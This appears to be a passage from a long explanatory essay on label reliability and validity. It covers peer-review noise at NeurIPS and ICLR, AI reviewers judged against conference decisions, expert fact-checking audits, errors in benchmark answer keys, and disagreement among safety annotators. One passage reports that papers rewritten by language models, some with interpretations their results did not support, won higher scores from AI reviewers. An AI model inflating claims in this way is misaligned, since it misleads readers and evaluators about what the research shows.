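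The actual figure for orals and spotlights was worse, at 89%. A rate of 74% would have meant about seven shared papers instead of three, and with numbers this small the difference could be chance. It may also be because the people who choose orals and spotlights consider how many attendees a paper will interest. Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest that this judgment is more subjective than scoring the paper.

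The committees did something closer to safety labelling when they decided which papers needed a separate ethics review, for example because of privacy, discrimination or harmful applications. One set of committees flagged 23 of the 882 papers, the other flagged 22, and only 3 papers were on both lists. They therefore agreed on 843 papers, or 95.6%. But flagging at random at those rates would have produced 95.0% agreement, so

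kappa = (0.9558 − 0.9503) / (1 − 0.9503) = 0.11

If an evaluator treated one set of flags as gold labels, the other committees would have a sensitivity of 13%. Kappa tends to be low for rare labels, but an overlap of 3 papers out of 42 flagged is still poor agreement. Beygelzimer and colleagues attribute the disagreement to uncertainty about what to flag. A flag is only a request for a second look, so it depends on the reviewer's threshold for making that request as well as on the paper's content.

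### Estimating the noise from one round of reviews

Few conferences can afford to review papers twice, so researchers have tried to estimate the same randomness from ordinary reviews. Cortes and Lawrence treated each score as the sum of three parts:

score = quality that all reviewers see + the reviewer's general leniency + the reviewer's own opinion of this paper

When they fitted this model to about 6,000 scores from 2014, the variances of the three parts came to 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. They concluded that, after correcting for leniency, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers did not share.

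The true share of private opinion is probably higher than these variances imply. If they were right, the average score from three reviewers would correlate with the average from three others at 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3), or 0.75, but the two committees' averages correlated at 0.55. The model also predicted that a second committee would accept about 63% of the first committee's choices, but in both experiments it accepted about half.

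In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) used a more elaborate method and found a similar problem. The data were public reviews of 36,113 papers from ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, between 2017 and 2025. For each year, Huang estimated how much of the variation in scores came from the papers and how much from the reviewers. Using a formula to convert scores into decisions, Huang then simulated two committees for every paper that had received one. The two committees disagreed on 20–25% of papers, depending on the year.

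The NeurIPS experiment offers a check on this method. Huang simulated committees of four from the 2021 ICLR scores, adjusted the acceptance rate to match NeurIPS, and found that the committees split on 21.9% of papers. The actual committees had split on 26.6% of the papers that authors did not withdraw, and a gap that large is unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.008). With committees of three, the simulated split is 24.0%, and chance could explain the remaining gap, but public records suggest that most NeurIPS papers had four reviewers that year.

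The method therefore seems to make committees look more consistent than they are. Huang attributes this to the public scores, which date from after the discussion. By then reviewers have read one another's comments and their scores have moved closer together, and the model counts this convergence as agreement about quality. This may also have affected the 2014 model. Area chairs may also be less predictable than the formula assumes, and adding randomness to their decisions raises the simulated split to 25.7%. The check is also poor at detecting underestimated noise, because the method would have passed it even if reviewers were about twice as noisy as Huang estimated.

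Neither source supports the complaint that review has become more random as conferences have grown. Beygelzimer and colleagues found no increase in randomness between 2014 and 2021, and Huang found no robust trend at ICLR, even though its submissions grew 24-fold. In simulations that always use two reviewers, disagreement rises by 0.62 percentage points a year. About two-thirds of that rise occurs because authors withdraw weak papers more often, which leaves a larger share of close calls. With ICLR's actual number of reviewers, which went from three to four in 2021, the rise is 0.25 points a year and statistically indistinguishable from zero. However, with only nine yearly figures, the test could reliably detect only a trend of about 0.6 points a year or more, so it can't rule out a slower change.

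### Scores and later citations

Cortes and Lawrence point out that the committees could have agreed perfectly and still been wrong, for example by accepting whichever papers had the most references. To test whether the scores track anything outside the review process, they looked up how often other researchers had cited the 2014 submissions after seven years. They used the logarithm of the citation count so that a few heavily cited papers would not dominate the analysis.

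Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between score and citations was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence could trace, it was 0.22. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

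Part of that contrast is a statistical effect, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores and a correlation shrinks when the range of scores is narrow. But even a correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in citations. Among accepted papers, citations correlated more strongly with reviewers' confidence in their own reviews (0.25) than with their quality scores, perhaps because reviewers feel surer about clearly written papers and other researchers cite those more.

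Reviewers' scores at more recent conferences also predict citations poorly. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *APRES*, used these scores to predict early citations for papers submitted to NeurIPS and ICLR between 2023 and 2025. Their predictions were off by close to 5.0 citations on average, compared with 5.3 for guessing the average citation count for every paper.

None of this proves that the reviewers misjudged the papers. Citations are also a proxy for merit, and they favour fashionable topics and large fields. A careful paper on a neglected problem may deserve its high score and still get few citations.

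### Decisions as ground truth for AI reviewers

Developers often score AI reviewers on how well they reproduce a conference's decisions, and use the NeurIPS 2021 experiment as the human baseline. An early example is *The AI Scientist* (2024), which describes a system that writes papers and reviews them. Its reviewer matched 70% of decisions on 500 ICLR papers, compared with 73% for humans. The paper calls the reviewer's F1 score of 0.57 "superhuman", compared with 0.49 for humans.

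Neither human figure is a demanding standard. The two NeurIPS committees agreed on 73% of the 764 decided papers, but a program that rejected every paper would have matched the committees' decisions 74% of the time. The F1 of 0.49 is the share of papers accepted by one committee that the other also accepted. F1 tends to be higher at conferences that accept a larger share of papers, so comparing it across conferences is misleading.

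Results in *GUIDE* (2025) show how misleading it can be to compare an AI reviewer's F1 score with that of humans. ICLR 2025 accepted 31.7% of papers, but an AI reviewer built on DeepSeek-R1 accepted 85.4% of them. It agreed with only 40.7% of the conference's decisions, yet its F1 was 49.5%, above the 48.4% listed for humans. *GUIDE* warns that the human numbers are only a rough reference.

A fairer test uses equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers, so that guessing scores 50%. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), humans score 66% on such a test. The AI reviewer scores 69% on papers from before its model's knowledge cutoff and 66% on later papers, which the model cannot have seen in training. Neither score differs significantly from the human score. The AI reviewer can therefore predict a committee's decision about as well as a second committee can, which is a respectable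 result because committees pool the judgment of several reviewers. But when two committees would have disagreed, the AI reviewer gets credit for matching whichever one happened to decide. Unreliable labels like these limit how accurately any score based on them can measure merit.

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives a different human standard from 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. Bao and colleagues took pairs of papers from the same conference and checked whether the reviewers listed first preferred the same paper as the reviewers listed second. The two sets of reviewers agreed 61.0% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Bao and colleagues then trained a model on scientists' ratings of AI-generated hypotheses. In biology, it correctly predicted 69% of the time which of two hypotheses a scientist would rate as more novel,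 and they report that their models' accuracy exceeds the agreement between reviewers.

The human task is harder because a different person usually reviews each paper in a pair, so a preference for one paper may only mean that the other got a stricter reviewer. The model had to predict how one scientist compared two hypotheses from the same paper, which removes differences in strictness. The 61.0% is useful evidence that reviewers disagree, but beating it on an easier task doesn't show that a model judges research better than they do.

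Some researchers see consistency as an advantage of AI reviewers. Zhao and colleagues had several models compare papers in pairs, ranked the papers by the results, and accepted the top quarter. They then measured how often two such "committees" disagreed and compared the rates with the 23% and 25.9% from NeurIPS. Models from the same company disagreed much less than the human committees. Zhao and colleagues conclude that AI review gives a more reliable and less random signal of quality.

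But running the same model twice is more like asking one reviewer to reread a paper than convening a new committee. Two models from one company also probably share much of their training. Comparing models from different companies is the closest parallel to the NeurIPS experiments. Many of these pairs were more consistent than the human committees, but some disagreed more often than a random baseline.

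In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) object that AI reviewers may agree because they share biases. In their tests on ICLR papers, AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with one another but at only 0.15 with human scores. They argue that human reviewers make different mistakes, which partly cancel out when a committee combines its views, while models trained on similar data tend to make the same ones. Since there is no ground truth for paper quality, we can't tell from the models' agreement whether they are less biased than people or just biased in the same direction.

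Agreement among AI reviewers is also limited evidence of their accuracy. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) gives an example in which three AI reviewers nominate 200 of 1,000 submissions. Unless the reviewers' errors are independent, the pattern of nominations is equally compatible with experts accepting all 200 or none.

Baumann and colleagues also found direct evidence that AI reviewers share a weakness. They had language models rewrite 60 papers without new experiments, then gave both versions to AI reviewers. The rewritten papers scored 0.45 points higher on average on a ten-point scale, and scores rose with every combination of rewriting model and reviewing model. Some of the gain may reflect clearer writing, but many of the changes just added cautious or emphatic words, and some added interpretations that the results did not support. Reviewers that all reward such changes will agree on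 higher scores that the research does not justify.

Their comparison with conference decisions is less convincing. On 8,015 ICLR papers, the scores in human reviews predicted acceptance better than the scores in AI-generated reviews, with an AUC of 0.822 against 0.710. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one.) But the area chairs saw both kinds of review before deciding, so the human scores may have predicted acceptance better because the area chairs trusted those reviews more, not because the reviews were more accurate.

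Evaluators can also ask experts to judge each criticism in a review instead of relying on a single accept-or-reject decision. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports such a study of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Pairs of experts agreed 84.7% of the time on whether a human reviewer's criticism was correct, but kappa was only 0.12 because they seldom agreed on which criticisms were wrong. For criticisms from AI reviewers, they agreed 87.6% of the time and kappa was 0.47. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) plants known errors in papers and checks whether AI reviewers find them, so it doesn't need experts to judge each criticism.

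## When experts agree and are wrong

Agreement can't reveal a mistake that every expert makes. Suppose three pharmacists use the same reference book to check 100 chatbot answers about the maximum dose of a drug. The manufacturer has halved the maximum since the book came out. The pharmacists flag 30 answers that exceed the old limit and pass the rest, including 40 that recommend doses between the new limit and the old one. They agree on all 100 answers, so their kappa is 1, but they have mislabeled 40 of them.

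These labels are perfectly reliable but have poor validity. Validity is how far labels track the target. Petersen's *Validity* quotes a slightly wider definition from the testing profession's 2014 *Standards*, which defines it as how well evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. By that definition, the same labels can be valid for one purpose and invalid for another, so the pharmacists' labels would be an excellent measure of whether a chatbot follows the old book.

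The vocabulary of testing makes the two ideas easy to confuse. Classical test theory treats every score as a "true score" plus random error, but the true score is only the average that endless repetitions of the same procedure would give. Lee and Harris (2025) explain in *Reliability in Educational Measurement* that it is not the real amount of whatever the test is supposed to measure. If every pharmacist with that book would pass an answer, its true score is "pass", even if the dose is dangerous. Lee and Harris add that systematic influences such as rater bias threaten validity, but that estimates of reliability rarely account for them.

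### The limit that reliability sets

Reliability does restrict validity in one direction. In classical test theory,

label = true score + error

reliability = variance of true scores / variance of labels

If the error is unrelated to the target, only the true score can track the target, which gives

correlation(label, target) = correlation(true score, target) × √reliability

No correlation exceeds 1, so a label's correlation with its target can't exceed the square root of its reliability. *On the Unreliability of Test–Retest Reliability* calls this square root the reliability index. A reliability of 0.81 allows a correlation of up to 0.90, and 0.25 allows up to 0.50. The two NeurIPS committees' average scores correlated at 0.586, so on these assumptions neither committee's scores could correlate with merit above 0.77.

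The theory assumes that errors average zero and are unrelated to the true scores and to one another. The evaluator also has to estimate reliability from the right kind of repetition. Lee and Harris stress that no single definition of a repetition is correct, and that an estimate that omits a source of error will usually be too high. For example, two radiologists who trained in the same clinic may agree more than two who trained separately. An evaluator who tests only radiologists from the same clinic will set the limit too high for labels meant to represent radiologists in general.

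The formula sets an upper limit on validity but no lower limit. In the earlier example, the twin review panels had a kappa of 0.42 when 1% of responses were unsafe. When two raters flag equally often, kappa equals the correlation between their labels, so the upper limit is √0.42, or 0.65. Each panel's correlation with the truth reaches that limit because the panels' errors are independent.

Now suppose the second panel makes exactly the same errors as the first. Kappa and the limit both rise to 1, but the correlation with the truth is still 0.65. If both panels had completely misunderstood the task, that correlation could have been zero. Automated judges can also share errors, for example by favouring whichever answer comes first. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, warns that high agreement between these judges doesn't rule out shared errors.

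### Experts tested on known answers

To detect shared errors, an evaluator needs some items whose answers don't depend on the experts' verdicts. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) used such items to test experts checking deep-research reports, the long syntheses of scientific literature that AI agents write after searching the web.

The researchers recruited PhD students in fields such as public health and control theory, each with a first-author paper in the area they would check. Each student wrote six research questions, and three AI systems produced reports on them. The student chose the three reports they felt most confident they could verify. The researchers sampled 40 important or risky claims from each report, and the student marked each claim as supported by the literature, contradicted by it, or inconclusive.

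About a quarter of the items were hidden tests. For 120 of these 143, the researchers had taken a real sentence from a report and planted an error, such as reversing cause and effect or citing the wrong paper. The other 23 were narrow claims, such as a single statistic, that a model and then a person had checked against the cited source. The students knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

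Working alone, the students were right about only 60.8% of the hidden claims, despite reporting high confidence. If "contradicted" and "inconclusive" count as one answer, "unsupported", then giving that answer every time would have scored 84%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the students didn't know what share of the claims were unsupported. At most 23 of their 56 mistakes can have been on true claims, so they accepted at least 33 of the 120 planted errors, or 28%. If they recognised every true claim, they accepted 56 of the errors, or 47%.

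The students' labels on ordinary claims were probably more than 60.8% accurate, because most ordinary claims are true. Apart from the planted errors, 27% of the claims in the finished test set were unsupported. A student who accepts every true claim and misses 47% of the false ones would label 87% of these claims correctly, if natural errors are as hard to spot as planted ones. But fact-checking is meant to catch false claims, and the students missed many of them.

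The known answers also rest on somebody's judgment. About a month later, the researchers showed the students how each hidden claim was built, and the students confirmed 99.3% of the answers. This check would have exposed badly made tests, although it is easy to agree that a sentence is wrong after seeing where the error was inserted.

### Auditing instead of labelling

Huang and colleagues then had the same experts judge disagreements between an AI fact-checker and the existing labels. The fact-checker reviewed each claim, and when it disagreed with the current label, it had to submit evidence and a written argument. The expert compared this with the case for the existing label and decided which was stronger. The researchers updated the label where necessary before scoring the fact-checker. They ran three of these audits, each with a stronger fact-checker.

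| Stage | Fact-checker | Accuracy of labels on hidden claims |
|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | – | 60.8% |
| First audit | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% |
| Second audit | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% |
| Third audit | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% |

Amazon's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, an article about the project, attributes the improvement to auditors having an easier task than labellers. Auditors compare two concrete cases, while labellers have to find and interpret all the evidence themselves. Taking a second look may also explain some of the improvement, since the study had no group that rechecked the claims without AI help.

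In the first audit, the expert had been right and the fact-checker wrong on 23 hidden claims. The experts kept the right answer on 19 of them, so they did not simply defer to the AI. On another 40 claims the expert had been wrong and the fact-checker right, and the experts switched on 32. Both had been wrong on 16 claims, and the experts corrected none of these. An audit starts only when the expert and the fact-checker disagree, so the procedure cannot find an error they share.

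The audits also make the benchmark's results harder to interpret. DeepFact-Eval, which the same team built, scored 83.4% against the final labels when running on GPT-4.1, compared with 69.1% for the best earlier system. But those labels had been revised partly in response to DeepFact-Eval's challenges, and most of the other systems had not been used to challenge them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated revisions can tune a benchmark to the challenger's tendencies. They plan a new expert audit whenever the accumulated changes exceed 5% of the labels.

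Experts can do much better on other tasks. *Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity* (2026) cites a study in which 1,324 trained evaluators each rated four ten-minute classroom videos. Their overall accuracy was high but varied considerably from person to person.

### A model that outperforms its raters

Classroom ratings can also look sound on standard metrics when they are not. *All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2025) analysed ratings of fourth- and fifth-grade mathematics lessons in four US school districts. The 63 raters had backgrounds in mathematics, had passed certification exams and attended regular meetings to keep their scoring consistent. Even so, the correlation between two raters ranged from 0.19 to 0.47 across the 13 aspects of teaching they scored.

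Hardy trained several encoders, language models that convert text into numbers, to predict the ratings from lesson transcripts. The models' correlations with a randomly chosen rater ranged from 0.33 to 0.57 and were higher than the human figure on all 13 aspects, so the models looked "super-human" by the usual metrics.

A model can agree with an expert rater more closely than another expert does without being a better judge of teaching. On the quality of teachers' explanations, two raters correlated at 0.27. A model that perfectly predicted the average expert's rating would correlate with a single rater at √0.27, or 0.52, because its predictions would contain none of the random error that individual raters add. The encoders reached 0.46, and on all 13 aspects they scored between the human correlation and its square root, the reliability limit. A model can therefore beat individual raters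 by learning what they have in common, including their shared mistakes.

Hardy's further tests found problems in both the labels and the models. One test estimated how much of the variation in ratings came from lasting differences between teachers. In ratings of teachers' explanations, that share was 15% for the human raters and zero for the encoders. Hardy suggests that the encoders had learned speech patterns that accompany high scores but have no specific connection to good explanations. The human figure is also low, though some of the remaining variation may be real, since a teacher can explain one lesson well and the next badly. On another aspect of teaching, all the encoders were biased against Black teachers, probably because very few of the training examples had the highest rating.

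Hardy also estimated what the correlation between two sets of ratings would be without random error, by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two sets' reliabilities. For human raters, the corrected figure was 1.0, and Hardy concludes that the ratings would converge if infinitely many experts rated the same lesson. They would converge on the experts' average opinion, which could still be a poor guide to good teaching. Hardy cautions that a corrected value of 1.0 may also mean that the errors were not random.

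### Errors in benchmark answer keys

Recent audits have found many errors in expert-written answer keys for mathematics and science exam questions. These keys should be among the safest gold labels, because other specialists can usually check the answers.

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions written by experts. The research organisation FutureHouse audited it in July 2025 and concluded that about 30% of its chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. *HLE-Verified* (2026), which cites that audit, reports a check of the whole exam. The checkers verified some questions, revised others and set aside a group whose answers remain in dispute. The models tested scored 7–10 percentage points higher on average on the revised exam, and 30–40 points higher on the questions that had been faulty.

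A later study, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), closely reviewed 99 of the exam's physics questions and found that 16 had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. The researchers had selected questions that need several steps of reasoning, so the rate may not apply to the rest of the exam.

Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI. Many of the problems take a specialist hours or days to solve. Value the Markets' *Epoch AI Revises FrontierMath Benchmark After Identifying Errors* reports that earlier estimates put the error rate at 7–10%. But in May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check the flags.

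According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the revised version released in June addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. In Tier 4, the hardest group, it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7. If a perfect mathematician could earn no credit on those 19 problems, they would have scored 62% on the old Tier 4.

Some errors were in the questions rather than the answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes a public problem with a mistake in its wording, so the printed problem differed from the one its author intended. Several models had correctly solved the printed version.

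Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose after the revision but the models' rankings stayed broadly similar. The old answer key was therefore reasonably valid for ranking models but much less so for measuring how much difficult mathematics they could do.

Huang and colleagues re-examined cases in which DeepFact-Eval had disagreed with the labels of two older fact-checking datasets. Its estimated accuracy rose from 84.6% to 94.7% on one and from 82.0% to 93.0% on the other. The higher scores are probably closer to the truth, but checking only disagreements can exaggerate an improvement. It can only raise a system's score, because auditors never examine items on which the system and the label make the same mistake.

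### Does checking ever end?

The hidden claims in *DeepFact* provided a standard for judging the experts, but the researchers had to verify those claims first. Doctors check X-ray readings against tissue samples, yet pathologists disagree about tissue too. A sceptic can turn this pattern into a general argument:

1. To validate a label, an evaluator must show that it tracks the target.
2. Nobody can compare a label with the target directly. They can only compare it with the verdict of another standard.
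3. The comparison validates the label only if the other standard is better and somebody has already validated it.
4. Validating that standard requires a third, which requires a fourth, and so on without end.

Therefore, nobody ever validates a label.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one premise. Premise 2 is doubtful for planted errors, because a researcher who reverses a well-established cause and effect knows the new sentence is false without asking another rater. Premise 3 is the weakest, because researchers can learn in several ways from comparing the label with a standard that is no better.

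One way to catch errors that experts share is to compare methods that fail for different reasons. Suppose two methods each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They are both right on 64% of items and both wrong on 4%, so when they agree, they are right about 94% of the time. This works even if neither method is better than the other and there is no perfect standard to check them against.

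The sceptic can reply that we don't know whether the errors are independent. Campbell and Fiske proposed a partial test in 1959, the multitrait-multimethod matrix, which Stanford AIMS Lab applies to AI. Evaluators measure several abilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, with several methods, such as multiple-choice and open-ended questions. A multiple-choice test of reasoning should correlate more strongly with an open-ended test of reasoning than with a multiple-choice test of knowledge. If it doesn't, the scores largely reflect the question format. The matrix can still miss an error that affects every method, for example if a model has memorised the material behind all the reasoning questions.

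Researchers can also check whether labels predict later outcomes. Thomas and colleagues argue that labels for educational AI should be valid and predictive of better learning, and that researchers rely too heavily on agreement between raters. If an expert labels some tutoring moves as helpful, researchers can test whether students who receive them learn more. Even an imperfect measure of learning can work for this test, because labels unrelated to helpfulness would be unlikely to predict it repeatedly.

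This works only when a suitable outcome exists. *Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity* notes that estimates of teachers' performance from their students' test gains rest on assumptions that rarely hold and are unstable from year to year. These estimates could correlate poorly with classroom ratings even if the ratings were excellent. Unreliability in a label also limits its correlation with an outcome, just as it limits its correlation with the target.

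The philosopher Hasok Chang offers a historical answer in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Early makers of thermometers faced a similar regress. To check that mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, they needed to know the temperature, which required a thermometer they could trust.

They started with the sense of touch, which is crude but good enough to distinguish boiling water from ice. An instrument whose fluid rose in the heat and fell in the cold agreed with touch in these clear cases, which gave people some reason to trust it. They could then use it to correct touch. Lukewarm water feels warm to a chilled hand and cool to a heated one, but the instrument gives the same reading for both. The less accurate standard had helped to establish the better one, which is the opposite of what premise 3 requires.

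Later investigators improved the instruments by testing them for consistency. In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault compared thermometers of the same type with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, so they could not all be right, while air thermometers agreed much better. Instruments of one type can share an error, so this didn't prove that air thermometers were accurate, but it gave Regnault a reason to prefer them without knowing the true temperature. Chang calls this kind of gradual self-correction epistemic iteration.

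On Chang's account, we can reject the sceptic's conclusion without claiming that any thermometer was ever beyond doubt. Validation comes in degrees, and a standard can become more trustworthy as it passes more tests. But repeated revision doesn't guarantee improvement. Huang and colleagues could show that their audits made the labels more accurate because they had a hidden set of claims with known answers. Without those claims, growing agreement between the experts and the AI fact-checkers might have meant only that both were increasingly making the same mistakes.

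## When disagreement is not error

A student in the *DeepFact* study who accepted a planted error was simply wrong. Many safety labels have no such answer behind them, so when raters disagree, an evaluator can't assume that somebody made a mistake. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish three reasons why raters disagree about whether an AI's output is safe:

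- A rater misunderstood or botched the task. For example, the instructions ask only about the chatbot's reply, but the rater judges the user's message as well.
- The written policy is ambiguous. A ban on "offensive language" doesn't tell raters what to do with a slur quoted in a history lesson.
- The raters hold different values. Two people can understand both the policy and the reply and still disagree about whether it is harmful.

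Labels can differ because of mistakes, ambiguous wording, or differences in values, and a majority vote treats all three alike. Training and quality checks reduce mistakes, and better wording reduces ambiguity. Neither will make people with different values agree, so somebody has to decide whose view should count.

*BeaverTails* (2023), which describes a large set of chatbot answers with safety labels, gives an example of a clearer policy increasing agreement. Crowdworkers first judged in one step whether an answer was harmful, and disagreed so often that much of the data was unusable. The researchers then had them check for 14 specific kinds of harm, and agreement in quality tests rose by about 15%.

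Ambiguity is often hard to separate from values, as Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge. A policy that an AI should encourage freedom and equality is vague, but anyone who makes it precise has to choose between rival ideas of each.

### Inferring a rater's policy

Asking raters why they disagree is expensive, and people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. Oesterling and colleagues instead infer each rater's implicit policy from the labels. They first had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, list the safety-relevant words and phrases in a set of texts. Merging similar entries left 483 concepts, such as "weaponry" and "drug acquisition", and another model marked which concepts each text contained.

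For each rater, an algorithm then looks for a short list of rules that reproduces the rater's labels. Under one list, a text might be unsafe if it mentions explosives, or if it mentions both an illegal substance and a way of taking it. If no rule applies, the prediction is "safe". Every list uses the same concepts, so the researchers can compare two raters by checking which rules appear in only one rater's list.

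The method was tested on language models acting as raters. When GPT-4o was told to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another, the inferred rules differed in the same way. Across five models and two datasets, the rules correctly predicted 71–83% of a model's labels on new items. The rules therefore describe a rater's policy only roughly and miss a good deal of it.

### What the raters in DICES disagreed about

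Oesterling and colleagues then applied the method to human raters, using a dataset of 350 conversations described in *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023). In each conversation, someone tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. For every conversation, 123 raters in the United States judged the chatbot's last reply by answering 16 questions on topics such as harm, bias and misinformation. A "yes" to any question counted as a rating of unsafe. A safety expert also gave each reply a gold label, which five other experts checked.

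Oesterling and colleagues compared individual raters' rules with rules inferred from the gold labels and found three patterns of disagreement. Some raters flagged harmless replies because the user had said something harmful, which the researchers classify as misunderstanding the task. Others flagged replies that changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. A third group objected when the chatbot asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had passed these replies, but the researchers attribute the last two patterns to an ambiguous policy, which didn't specify whether deflecting or asking a question was good enough.

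These diagnoses are partly guesswork. The rules show what predicts a rater's label but not why, as Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge. A rater who flags friendly replies to bigots may have misread the instructions, or may think that friendliness to bigots is harmful. Carelessness may also explain some of the rules. The study's 43,050 ratings include those of 19 raters whom Aroyo and colleagues had excluded for low quality, for example because they rushed or gave every conversation the same label.

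The three patterns also don't explain the larger mismatch. Aroyo and colleagues found that the gold label differed from the raters' majority vote on 34% of conversations. Only the experts considered the reply unsafe in 30% of conversations, and only the majority did in 4%. The inferred rules can only contain reasons to call a reply unsafe, so comparisons based on them mostly pick up cases where a rater was stricter than the experts.

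The researchers also inferred rules for demographic groups. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice, and the chatbot replied kindly, then changed the subject to Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call the reply unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Most groups had their own rules identifying replies that the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. Training a system only on majority labels would leave out these objections.

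Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding such rules to the majority's. This would protect groups that see a danger others miss. But each group could only make the combined policy stricter, so a group that wanted frank answers about sex or drugs would lose every dispute.

### The BeaverTails estimate

Oesterling and colleagues also estimate that 3,000 to 6,000 labels in BeaverTails could change if different people relabeled the data. They extrapolated this figure from labels by five language models rather than from new human labels. The models labeled answers about drugs and weapons, and each pair of models disagreed on 10–20% of them. The models split almost evenly on one reply that gave the typical pay of a cartel's drug couriers.

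The researchers expect people to disagree more than the models did, because earlier studies found that models disagree less than human raters. But the models were only asked to choose "safe" or "unsafe" and received no other guidelines. The BeaverTails workers had 14 categories and two months of feedback, and by the end their agreement in quality checks had reached 88–92%. The estimate is a reasonable warning that many safety labels are unstable, but if people relabelled the data, the result could fall above or below the estimated range.

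### One correct label or a spread of judgments

*Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) notes that the dominant assumption in machine learning, including its standard textbooks, has long been that each item has a correct label and disagreement is noise to remove. There is good evidence for this view. The eye doctors in Krause's study misgraded photographs most often because they overlooked a tiny lesion. Pooling judgments can also get close to the truth. In *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, Kucharski recalls a competition that Francis Galton described in 1907, in which hundreds of people guessed the weight of an ox. Their average was 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198.

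Supporters of this view can extend it to contested subjects. Two raters who disagree about whether a joke is offensive may be answering different questions, such as whether it offends them personally or whether it breaks the site's rules. Once the evaluator specifies the question, it may have a correct answer. A developer must also either release a reply or block it, so somebody eventually has to settle on one label. Supporters can also argue that a system can be wrong only if some labels are correct.

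The opposing view, perspectivism, is that for some targets the spread of judgments is the truth. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) describes a strong version that keeps every judgment and studies the full distribution. Suppose 60 of 100 people find a joke offensive. On this view, the other 40 are not mistaken, because there is no further fact about the joke for them to get wrong. A majority vote records "offensive", just as it would if all 100 people had objected. A system that predicts a 60–40 split describes the joke's reception more accurately than one that predicts everyone will be offended, but both get full marks when scored against the majority label.

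*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that this kind of variation "cannot and should not be eliminated". It cites an analysis of two datasets in which people chose between AI answers. They disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those disagreements.

A consensus rule can produce a label that most raters did not choose. Kucharski gives an example from GoEmotions, a dataset of Reddit comments tagged with emotions. Five people tagged the comment "Good because I've been waiting since September!" Their answers included joy, relief, admiration and gratitude, but only "approval" appeared twice. An emotion needed at least two votes to be kept, so the official label became "approval", although three of the five had not chosen it. A model trained on these labels predicted the consensus better than 87% of the human raters did, but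 it had learned the result of a voting rule, which is different from learning to recognise emotions.

The example doesn't refute the traditional view, though. The person who wrote the comment presumably felt something, so there may be a correct answer that none of the raters could see.

The two views also conflict less than they seem to, because even a question about the range of opinion, such as "What share of American adults would find this joke offensive?", has one correct answer. Much of the dispute is about which question evaluators should ask. Kucharski suggests that they decide whether to reproduce one expert's judgment, the outcome of a particular voting rule, or the whole range of opinion.

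### A slide, an insult and a recipe

Doctors diagnose multiple myeloma, a cancer of white blood cells called plasma cells, partly by counting these cells in bone marrow. As Gitau (2026) explains in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, the World Health Organization's criteria require abnormal plasma cells to make up at least 10% of the marrow. But these cells range in appearance from normal to highly abnormal, and experienced doctors classify the borderline ones differently.

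Suppose a slide shows 200 cells. Every expert labels 16 of them as plasma cells, and 40% of the experts give the same label to each of 10 borderline cells. A majority vote rejects all 10, which gives 16/200, or 8%. If each borderline cell instead counts as 0.4 of a plasma cell, the total is 20/200, or 10%, and the slide reaches the threshold. Gitau favours these fractional labels, called soft labels, because a majority vote discards the information that a cell was borderline.

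The spread of opinion is useful here, but it doesn't establish the patient's condition. Gitau argues that when two specialists disagree about a cell, neither is simply wrong. That is plausible for the exact boundary between cell types, which is partly a convention. But the course of the disease doesn't depend on the specialists' opinions, and further tests can show which of them was closer to being right. The 40% reflects uncertainty about a fact, and evaluators should keep it until there is better evidence.

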